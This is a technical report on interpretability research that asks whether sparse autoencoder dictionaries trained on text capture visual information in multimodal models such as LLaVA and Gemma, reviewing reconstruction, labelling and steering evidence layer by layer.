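# Whether sparse dictionaries trained on text capture visual information in multimodal models

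## How images enter a language model, and what a sparse dictionary is

In this report, a multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. The model represents images and text internally as lists of numbers, called vectors, and nobody can tell just by looking at these vectors what information the model has extracted from an image.

Sparse dictionaries are one of the main tools for studying a language model's internal vectors. A sparse dictionary is a long, learned list of directions, and it approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction usually has a short English label. Research groups have published dictionaries for several open models and trained most of these dictionaries on text alone. Whether a dictionary trained on text still describes the vectors that come from a photograph depends on how the photograph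 enters the model and what the dictionary learned to fit.

### From photograph to answer

Much of the research on this question uses the LLaVA design, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It joins two separately trained networks, a vision encoder and a language model, through a small trained connection. The running example here is a model that Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built for *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. Its vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Its language model is Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model tuned to follow instructions.

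Suppose the photograph shows a dog asleep on a sofa and the user asks what animal it is. The encoder divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of square patches and turns each of the 256 patches into a vector. Its layers then pass information between the patches, so the vector for a patch of sofa may also contain information about the dog. CLIP also produces one vector for the whole image, which Venhoff and colleagues discard, keeping the 256 patch vectors.

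The language model takes vectors of a different length, so a trained map called the projector converts these vectors to that length. In the original LLaVA, the projector multiplies every patch vector by the same matrix W, so H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's output and H the result. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the projector in a later version, LLaVA-1.5, converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The converted vectors are the image tokens. A word token (a word or piece of a word) gets its vector from a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. An image token has no row in that table, and the projector's arithmetic does not force it to match any word's vector.

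The model now receives a single sequence consisting of an opening marker, followed by the 256 image tokens and then the question. A short question adds perhaps ten tokens, so image tokens make up over nine-tenths of the sequence. Image positions are the places in the sequence that hold image tokens, and text positions are those that hold word tokens.

From here on, the language model processes all positions the same way. Gemma-2-2b-it has 26 layers, and at each position a vector called the residual stream passes through all of them. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one position to another, and a small network called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Because attention in Gemma 2 reaches only backwards in the sequence, the image positions receive no information about the user's question, while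 the text positions, which come afterwards, can receive information about the dog. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, outputs a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Gemma 3 takes larger images and splits each into 4,096 patches, which it pools into 256 image tokens that can attend to one another in both directions (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists upper limits for Gemma 3's successor that range from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

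### Three builds

Models that look alike in this description can have very different training histories. Results about dictionaries depend on how much the language model itself changed when image input was added.

In the running example, Venhoff and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, first on 595,000 image–caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. A frozen language model produces exactly the same vectors for text as before, so a dictionary made for it still fits its text equally well, and any misfit on a photograph must come from the photograph. Freezing keeps the experiment clean but makes the model less capable. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, the frozen model gives the exact answer 39.6% of the time, against 62.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on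 images.

LLaVA uses the fine-tuned build. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. Developers can also fine-tune by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Either way, a dictionary made for the original language model is then applied to image tokens in an altered model. If it describes a photograph badly, researchers have to test it on plain text too before attributing the failure to the image tokens.

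Some models learn from images and text together from an early stage. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls this early fusion, and uses late fusion for adding vision to a language model that has already finished training on text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes an early-fusion model whose pretraining data mixes images with text, although its vision encoder is ready-made and stays frozen. Such a model has no text-only ancestor, so researchers have to train a dictionary on the multimodal model itself, though they can still train it on text alone. The dictionary then matches the model's weights, as in the frozen build, but the model has learned from text and images together.

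The field is moving towards this third build. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that take in visual data during base training. Evidence from frozen and fine-tuned models is easier to get, but it may therefore transfer poorly to the models people will want to inspect.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model drops the vision encoder and passes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix straight into the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) paired 797 photographs with matching captions, wrong captions and no captions, and compared the image vectors layer by layer. The text made almost no difference to the vectors up to layer 12 of 48, after which they diverged quickly. The early layers seem to do what a separate encoder does in other models. A text-trained dictionary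 applied at layer 5, for example, would be applied to image vectors at a stage of processing that LLaVA still handles inside its vision encoder.

### The sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely mean anything by themselves. Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that each vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and that each direction represents something recognisable. Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder.

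It is a small network with two parts, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define as follows. Let x be a vector of n numbers taken from the model. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec.

Here f(x) is a list of M numbers, with M much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each of the M entries is a feature. It has a rule for when it fires, which comes from the encoder, and a direction that it adds when it does, which is its column of W_dec. At the word "dog" the decoder might add six units of a direction for dogs and two units of a direction for household pets, and miss the rest. What it misses is the reconstruction error. (Lieberum and colleagues say "latent" for an entry of the dictionary and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Most of the literature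 says "feature" for both.)

Training makes the following loss small over billions of vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the features that fired, and the constant λ sets the penalty for each one. A higher λ gives shorter, more readable descriptions that leave more out.

Dictionaries differ mainly in the activation function σ. A ReLU dictionary sets negative values to zero and is trained with a penalty on the size of the activations, rather than on the number that are nonzero, to keep most features at zero. A TopK dictionary keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a threshold for each feature, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the others to zero.

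The choice between TopK and JumpReLU affects how easy it is to notice when a dictionary fits an image poorly. An encoder accepts any vector of the right length, even one the dictionary is not suited to. Qwen-Scope, a TopK suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses K = 50 or K = 100. Such a dictionary describes any vector with about that many features, whether it came from a sentence, a photograph or random noise, so the number of active features is no sign of a good fit. With JumpReLU the number can vary, and an unusual count is at least a hint of a poor fit.

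Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The loss never included image tokens, so the dictionaries were not trained to reconstruct them. Other suites were trained similarly. The table is based on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with details from the suites' own reports.

| Suite | Language model | Training data |
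|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama, a public text corpus |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | text like that used to pretrain Gemma 1 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3, plus chats |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | in-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu, a public text corpus |

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries for Gemma 3 on text, even though all but the smallest Gemma 3 models also accept images.

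### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder outputs an approximation of the vector it receives. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it receives an MLP's input and is trained to approximate the MLP's output, so it imitates one step of computation rather than describing a state. McDougall and colleagues write its loss as ‖MLP(x) − ŷ(x)‖², where ŷ(x) is the transcoder's output.

Researchers like transcoders for tracing how one feature leads to another. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of a transcoder feature on a later one is linear, so they can add up contributions along a path. But a transcoder misses whatever the residual stream carries past an MLP without the MLP acting on it, which could be a good deal of the information about a photograph. Transcoders can also be trained on images as well as text. Yang and colleagues trained theirs for Gemma-3-4B on a mixture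 of plain text and images with captions or questions.

### Where the labels come from

Training yields directions with no names. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of these features per layer, far too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use another language model to name them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect the passages of text on which a feature fires most strongly and give them to a stronger language model, which labels the feature with a short phrase summarising what the passages have in common.

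Google DeepMind (2025) shows an example from Gemma Scope 2, a feature labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails". The evidence for the label is a set of text fragments shaded by how strongly the feature fired, in which words such as "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince" stand out.

A feature's label is a guess about text, based on the passages where the feature fires most strongly. It does not cover the many weaker firings, and it is not based on any images. If a feature labelled "dogs" fires at an image position, the label is evidence only that the feature fires on writing about dogs. We need separate evidence that it also represents dogs in pictures. We can't simply repeat the labelling procedure on photographs, because an image position has only a vector, with no word to highlight and read. Yang and colleagues found such activations opaque and had to use the vision encoder's attention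 to work out which part of the picture each token drew on.

### Why reuse is tempting

The usual reason given for reusing a text dictionary is that training a new one on images and labelling its features would take a lot of computation. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for reuse in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents VISTA, a method that trains the projector so that image tokens fit an existing text dictionary. By their figures, Gemma Scope took about 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and relabelling the features for Gemma-2-2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model.

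Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, but that covered more than 400 dictionaries across models of three sizes, with over 30 million features in total. Training one dictionary for one layer would take a small fraction of that compute. The labelling figure is closer to what a single project would face. The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about 16,400 features each, so using one for each of 26 layers would leave about 426,000 features to label.

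A text dictionary also has two advantages over one trained on the vision encoder, where no text is involved. Kravets and colleagues point out that vision-encoder features are hard to name, since a feature that fires on dogs could stand for dogs, one breed, or running, and that these features do not show how the language model interprets the image afterwards. A text dictionary's features already have names, and the dictionary is applied inside the language model itself. An earlier finding was also encouraging, as Anthropic had found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, learned from text, that fired on images of the same things.

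A more recent method uses less compute to train dictionaries on images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) start from the Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope dictionaries and continue training them on 50,000 image–question pairs, a tiny dataset compared with the billions of tokens used to train dictionaries from scratch. This considerably weakens the argument for reusing text-trained dictionaries unchanged to save compute. It does less to weaken the argument for reusing them to keep their labels, because a feature whose direction moves during the extra training may no longer mean what its old label says, so the labels have to be checked again.

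## What "capturing" an image can mean, and the first evidence

Saying that a text-trained dictionary "captures" an image can mean any of five things. Each needs its own test, and a dictionary can pass one test and fail another on the same photograph. In the table, x is the activation at an image position, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i fires there, and x̂ is the dictionary's approximation of x.

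| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Firing | The image shows what the feature's label names, and fᵢ(x) is above zero at one or more image positions |
| Reconstruction | x̂ is close to x, so that the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is a small part of the whole |
| Prediction | The list f(x) is enough to tell what an unseen image shows |
| Meaning | The feature fires on images under the same condition as on text, so a "dogs" feature fires on photographs of dogs and stays at zero on the rest |
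| Use | The model's answer depends on the feature's direction, so removing that direction from the image positions changes what the model says about the dog |

Firing is the easiest criterion to satisfy. The model in the running example has 256 image positions, so a feature that fired at random on one position in a thousand would fire somewhere on about 23% of photographs, if the positions were independent. Some of those photographs would show the right thing by chance. Meaning is much harder to satisfy, because the feature also must not fire on anything else.

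Prediction, unlike meaning, doesn't involve the features' labels. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied features from text-trained dictionaries to LLaVA and used them to classify images in a task modelled on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories. The features performed nearly as well as LLaVA's own vision encoder. A classifier can get such a score even if the features' labels are wrong. For example, a feature labelled "invoices" that fires on every sunflower and on nothing else identifies sunflowers perfectly.

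### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and a dictionary has two features, "dog" = (1, 0, 0) and "grass" = (0, 1, 0). A sentence about a dog on a lawn produces the activation (2, 1, 0), which the dictionary reconstructs exactly as two times "dog" plus one times "grass". Every text activation in this model has a zero in the third position, so training on text did not push the dictionary to learn a feature that uses that position.

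A photograph of the same scene produces the activation (1, 0.6, 2). "Dog" fires at 1 and "grass" at 0.6, both correctly. The approximation is (1, 0.6, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 2). The squared length of the activation is 1² + 0.6² + 2² = 5.36 and that of the error is 4, so the dictionary misses about 75% of the activation's squared length. Someone who looked only at the list of active features would see an accurate description of the photograph and wouldn't notice the error.

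Whether the missing 75% matters depends on what the third number represents. If it equals 2 for every photograph, it only marks the vector as coming from an image. If it varies with the dog's breed or with where the dog is lying, the dictionary has lost detail that a user might ask about. We can't distinguish these cases from the size of the error alone.

Two models can have the same activation, features and error but differ in a later layer that decides whether the model answers "dog". In the first model, this layer computes its score from the first number, so removing the "dog" direction lowers the score from 1 to 0 and changes the answer. In the second, the layer computes its score from the third number, which happens to be high for animals in that model. Removing the "dog" direction then leaves the score at 2 and the answer unchanged.

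The same argument works for real models. Firing, reconstruction, prediction and meaning all depend only on the activations at some layer and the inputs that produced them. Two models that were identical up to layer 12 would therefore get identical results on all four at that layer, even if their later layers used the activations differently. To establish use, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes.

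### Firing and use come apart in practice

A small experiment at Anthropic shows the gap between a feature's label and its effect on plain text, where labels should be most reliable. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two transcoder features that fired on the same word. Both had examples about green, and both pushed directly towards green-related output words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes web pages use, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

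Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of such look-alikes, in each of which only one feature affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the text on which each feature fired most strongly. Labels are usually based on such text.

Prediction has the same weakness. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a linear classifier can find a direction in a model's activations that has no effect on what the model does. In the paper's experiments, steering LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with directions derived from text worked no better than steering them with random ones.

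Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway, so it did not show how the model normally reaches its answer. Conversely, if a model has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature on one of them may change nothing even though the model was using that feature.

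### Neurons that respond to pictures

The earliest evidence on images concerns individual neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs, and predates most work on sparse dictionaries. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, joined to BEIT, a vision encoder trained only on images. Both stayed frozen, so the only part that learned from images and text together was a single linear projector, trained on captions.

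They first checked whether the projector was already turning pictures into words. They replaced each projected image vector with the nearest vocabulary entries and scored how well those words matched the picture. The image vectors scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns taken from human descriptions (27.89). So the translation had to happen after the projector, and most of the neurons responsible were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. One neuron in layer 14 fired on horses in photographs and made the model more likely to produce words such as "horses" and "ponies".

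Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This is evidence that the model uses these neurons as well as that they fire, and it comes from an unusually clean setting. But only one model was tested, and Schwettmann and colleagues picked the neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun. Neurons are also part of the model, whereas a dictionary's directions come from a separate training run that may not have found the ones that matter for images.

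### Claude 3 Sonnet

A year later, a result from Anthropic made people hopeful about text-trained dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones.

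The training data contained no images. It also left out conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. Even so, features fired on matching pictures. Templeton and colleagues show this for four features that they had selected because they were easy to interpret:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- brain sciences
- monuments and popular tourist attractions
- transit infrastructure

Two features related to computer security gave stranger results. One that fires on insecure code also fired on images of people bypassing security measures. Another, which fires on discussions of software backdoors, also fired on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record typing) and jewellery concealing a USB drive. The jewellery has little in common with a software backdoor except the idea of something hidden, so the feature can't be responding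 to a particular word or shape.

The strongest single piece of evidence came from starting with an image instead of a feature. Given a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature that activated most strongly was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next two were for places in San Francisco and San Francisco phone numbers, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature trails. Millions of features could have ranked first, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

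This ranking, however, left out every feature that was also active on an image of Taylor Swift. Templeton and colleagues needed this filter because they had found "a set of content-nonspecific features" that often fired strongly on many different images. Whatever those features mean on text, they indicate very little about what a given picture shows. Venhoff and colleagues later ran into a similar problem and dropped every feature that fired on more than 5% of their images before comparing labels with pictures.

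The appendix says the images were hand curated, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and "not randomly sampled". On text, the team measured how well the four labels fitted by having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand firings of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. The strong firings all matched the label closely. The study gives no such figure for images. It doesn't report what share of bridge photographs make the bridge feature fire, or what share of other photographs do. It also reports explained variance (65%) only for text. In the grading scheme of Lamsiyah and colleagues, a label backed only by selected examples has weak support, and moderate support requires that the label predict firing on unseen positive and negative examples. The published ranking for the bridge used one positive image and one negative.

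The study does show that the model can use these directions, but it tests this only on text. When the team set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The study doesn't test whether Claude relies on the same direction when it recognises the bridge in a photograph.

Its own data also give reason to be cautious about inferring that a model uses a feature because the feature fires strongly. On two text prompts, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much removing it changed the output was only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five that mattered most to the answer, but it ranked 70th by strength of firing.

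### Some features, or most of the content?

The Claude result is strong evidence that some text-trained features transfer to images, since one good example is enough to show that transfer exists. It does not show that text-trained features describe most of what the model takes from an image. To establish such coverage, researchers would have to measure how much the dictionary leaves out on images they had not chosen for the purpose.

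If only one in a thousand of the 12 million live features transferred properly, that would still be 12,000 features. They could fill many figures with striking examples, even though the other 99.9% of the dictionary would be useless or misleading on images. The published examples would look the same if nearly all of the features transferred.

Templeton and colleagues call image activations "dramatically off-distribution" for their dictionary but write that it "successfully generalizes to them", an observation they describe as very preliminary. The claim of generalization is fair for the features they display, but it goes beyond what they measured if applied to the whole dictionary.

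Coverage was incomplete even on text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were more likely than rare ones to have their own feature. By the study's estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the same pattern holds for images, dictionaries would first miss details that people often see but rarely write down, such as the exact tilt of a cup or which of two similar chairs is nearer to the window. This is an extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to assume that dictionaries cover images better than text.

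A dictionary can represent something without having a feature specifically for it. For example, one with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for New York state. Counting features is therefore a poor way to measure coverage. Reconstruction error is better because it reflects what the features fail to describe even in combination. Venhoff and colleagues later measured this error at each layer, averaged over all image positions.

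### What a feature does when it fires weakly

A more basic problem with the Golden Gate Bridge feature is its name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response posted online, argues that the name fits only the strongest activations. On Anthropic's own rating scale, the text that typically activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that under 10% of activations deserve the name.

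Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed the same decline. They offer several possible reasons, including that weak activations may reflect the model's low confidence, that the feature may respond weakly to related things such as other San Francisco landmarks, and that the dictionary may have separated the concepts badly. They argue that the decline matters little because the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. A reader who replied to the post similarly suggested counting activations in proportion to their strength, but conceded that the weak ones do affect the output.

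That defence is reasonable for steering, where researchers push a feature far above its normal range, but less convincing for inferring what a model has seen. The post gives the example of a monitor that shuts a system down whenever the "code error" feature fires. With a low threshold, the monitor would stop the system over things that aren't code errors, and with a high one it would miss some real errors.

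Images make the threshold harder to set. On text, researchers can look up what a feature tends to fire on at a given strength. Those findings may not apply at image positions, where activations can have a different typical size and, as in the toy example, can point partly in directions that the dictionary never learned. A firing of 1 may be weak on text and strong on a photograph, or the reverse. A report that a feature "fires on images of bridges" is much more informative if it also includes how strongly the feature fires on those images and on images of other things.

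*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also separates two probabilities: the probability that a label is relevant, given that its feature fires, and the probability that the dictionary contains a feature for a concept, given that the concept matters. Anthropic measured the first, on text. For the second, the post took the 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from its smallest dictionary, looked for related features in the list from the largest, and found 7. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive and that a proper search would find more. That seems right, so the count is weak evidence about what the largest dictionary lacks. The distinction still holds, and both probabilities were unknown for images.

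### Pictures written as text

In more recent work at Anthropic, *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied ASCII art and SVG drawings. Both consist entirely of text, so the results are less direct evidence for visual transfer than they first appear. ASCII art builds an image from keyboard characters, and SVG is a code format that describes one as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. Using dictionaries from a middle layer of models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found features that fired on a concept in ordinary prose and also on drawings of it. One fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the characters that formed the eyes of an ASCII face, and on the circles that formed the eyes of an SVG face. The team had removed every comment in the code that might have revealed what the shapes depicted.

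The features depended heavily on context. The eye feature did not fire on an "@" alone, but it did after a few characters had sketched the top of a head. In SVG, it fired on a circle only after an earlier circle had set out the face, and it stopped firing when the team moved the eyes above the face in the code. Mistakes also depended on context. In a drawing of a dog, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the red collar once the curves of the mouth were no longer next to the eyes.

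Tarng and colleagues also tested whether such features could change a drawing. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face, asked for a similar one, and steered with features they had found using plain sentences. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a straight mouth at intermediate strengths and a frown at higher ones. Boosting "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word in the output worked better than features that respond to the concept in the input. This is another sign that a feature can respond to a concept without controlling what the model does with it. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

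The study makes transfer to photographs more plausible. A feature that fires on both the word "eyes" and a line of code for a small black circle is not tied to spelling, so there is less reason to expect it to be tied to writing at all.

But the model received no pixels. An SVG file enters it as ordinary text tokens, and web text contains plenty of code, so a text-trained dictionary was probably trained on similar activations. A photograph goes through an encoder and projector, which can produce vectors unlike any that text produces. In the toy example, the photograph has a 2 in third place, but an SVG drawing of a dog could well have a zero there, and the dictionary would then describe it without error.

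The dependence on order is also specific to drawings written as code. The model reads an SVG file from top to bottom, so it can't recognise an eye until it has read the code for the face. A LLaVA-style model doesn't have this limit with photographs, because its vision encoder has already mixed information from all the patches. A text-trained dictionary could handle every drawing in the Anthropic study correctly and still fail on a photograph of the same dog because of the encoder and projector, which the drawings never pass through.

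## How well text-trained dictionaries reconstruct image tokens

A dictionary can identify the right object in a photograph but leave out most of the vector, as in the toy example with the dog on the lawn. Researchers test for this in real models by applying a text-trained dictionary at every image position and comparing its reconstruction with the original vector. They find that the reconstruction is poor in the early layers. It improves with depth in Gemma 2 but stays poor throughout one LLaMA model. Researchers disagree about what the poor fit means, because newer methods find recognisable content in image tokens from the first layers onwards.

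### Measuring the misfit

The simplest measure is the mean squared error. For a layer with N image positions, Venhoff and colleagues compute

E = (1/N) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̂ᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the vector at image position i and v̂ᵢ is the dictionary's approximation of it. This number depends on scale. If every vector became ten times as long and the dictionary missed the same share of each, E would be a hundred times as large.

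The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for scale. Lieberum and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the error from always guessing the average vector. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than guessing the average, and scores can exceed 1. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses a slightly different formula, Var(x − x̂) / Var(x). The two versions nearly agree on text because training pushes the average error towards zero.

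The two versions of FVU can give very different scores on images. Suppose the toy model sees two photographs, a dog on a lawn with the activation (1, 0.6, 2) and an empty lawn with (0, 0.6, 2). The dictionary gets the first two numbers right and misses the third, so both errors are (0, 0, 2) and the mean squared error is 4. Each activation differs from their average by only 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.25. The first version of FVU is therefore 4 / 0.25 = 16, a terrible score. The second is 0, a perfect score, because the error is the same for both photographs and so has no variance. The dictionary still captures the whole difference between the photographs, since the number it misses is the same in both.

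The other common measure is the number of active features per token, written L0. Venhoff and colleagues divide L0 by the dictionary size and call the result sparsity, but "density" is a clearer name because a higher value means a less sparse description. For example, 82 active features in a dictionary of 16,384 give a density of 0.5%.

Lieberum and colleagues give most weight to how much worse the model becomes at predicting text when they replace its activations with the dictionary's approximations.

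### Why a large dictionary can still fail

Each residual stream vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about seven times as many directions. If the weights could be chosen freely, a few thousand of those directions would normally be enough to reproduce any vector exactly. A failure to reconstruct an image token would therefore normally come from limits on how the weights are chosen.

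However, the dictionary can only add feature directions together with nonnegative weights. For example, if a plane has three feature directions (right, up, and diagonally up and right), no such combination points left, even though there are more directions than dimensions. The sparsity penalty also limits the dictionary to a few dozen or a few hundred features at a time.

The encoder keeps the features that pass thresholds learned from text, rather than searching for the best combination. If an image token were a sum of 300 faint dictionary directions, each could fall just below its threshold. No feature would then fire, and the approximation would consist only of the decoder's constant term, even though the dictionary contained every direction needed to describe the token.

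### Late convergence in a frozen model

Venhoff and colleagues ran the first detailed test on the model in the running example, in which a linear projector connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. They used 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, each with an image, an instruction and an answer.

For each example they also built a text-only version, which began "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer and then the question. This gave the language model in words the information it would otherwise have had to take from the image. They ran both versions through the model and applied each layer's Gemma Scope dictionary to the image positions, to the text positions of the multimodal input, and to every position of the text-only version except the opening marker. The text-only version is the baseline because it shows the dictionary's error and density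 on material like its training data.

In the early layers, image positions had higher error and higher density than text. Both fell close to text levels around layer 18 of 26. The matching rate rose steeply at about the same depth. This rate is the share of images in which a judge model finds what the label of at least one of the strongest features describes. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image content is "fully mapped onto LLM features" in these later layers and misaligned in earlier ones.

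The three curves agree, so it is unlikely that the late layers just happen to have smaller errors. But "fully mapped" is too strong, because the paper sets no threshold for convergence, and the dictionary still reconstructs image tokens imperfectly when its error on them falls to the level for text.

### What freezing rules out

Because the language model was frozen during training on images, changes to its weights can't explain the misfit. A smaller mismatch remains because the Gemma Scope team trained the dictionaries on the base model, Gemma-2-2b, while the experiment used the instruction-tuned version.

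That mismatch seems minor. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested Gemma Scope on both the base and tuned models, replacing activations with its approximations over 409,000 tokens of web text. This increased the prediction loss by 0.8631 in the base model and by 0.8860 in the tuned one, a difference of about 3%. The text-only baseline also uses the tuned model, so the mismatch should raise the text curve too, and can't easily explain a gap between text and images.

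For models whose developers changed the language model, the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries largely transfer between base and fine-tuned language models. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues studied LLaVA-MORE, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on images. They started from the text-trained Llama Scope dictionaries and continued training one set on the text positions of image–question pairs and another on the image positions. The directions in the text-position dictionaries barely changed at any layer. Those in the image-position dictionaries changed substantially in the shallow layers and stayed close to the originals only in deeper ones.

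This suggests that fine-tuning on images leaves most text directions in place, and that even in a fine-tuned model, a poor fit at image positions comes mainly from the image tokens. Kissane and colleagues' result shows only that a dictionary still works after the weights change when the input is still text. It doesn't show whether the dictionary works on other kinds of input.

After the extra training, the average FVU was 0.005 at text positions and 0.037 at image positions, with only 50 features active per token. The image figure was higher even though the image-position dictionaries had trained on nearly nine times as many tokens (28.4 million against 3.2 million), but it still left only 3.7% of the variance unexplained. A small number of features therefore seems to be enough to reconstruct image tokens in this model, though the original text dictionary did not have the right ones. Both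 figures could be misleadingly low if a few very long vectors supply most of the variance, because a dictionary could then score well by fitting only those vectors.

### Gemma converges and LLaMA does not

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurement on more models. For comparison with their own method, VISTA, they trained ordinary projectors without its dictionary constraint. They used three instruction-tuned language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B) and three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from images without captions. Each encoder produced 256 image tokens, and the team computed the curves from 1,000 samples.

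With ordinary projectors, both Gemma models showed the late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues found. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, the image and text curves met only near the end of the network, somewhat later than layer 18. The curves never met in LLaMA-3.1-8B. At every depth, its image tokens had high error and density, and the matching rate stayed low.

Late convergence therefore doesn't occur in all multimodal models. Kravets and colleagues suggest that, without guidance, a projector has more trouble mapping images into LLaMA's internal space. That may be right, but the difference could also come partly or entirely from the dictionaries. The Gemma models used Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 features. LLaMA used Llama Scope dictionaries, which another group trained on different text and which have eight features for every dimension of the model.

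The LLaMA models got a good deal of usable information from their image tokens, even though the dictionary reconstructed those tokens poorly at every layer. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, the unconstrained LLaMA models gave the exact answer 39.6% to 41.3% of the time, depending on the encoder. The unconstrained Gemma-2-2B models, whose tokens did converge, scored 40.5% to 43.5%. High reconstruction error is therefore not proof that a language model can't use its image tokens.

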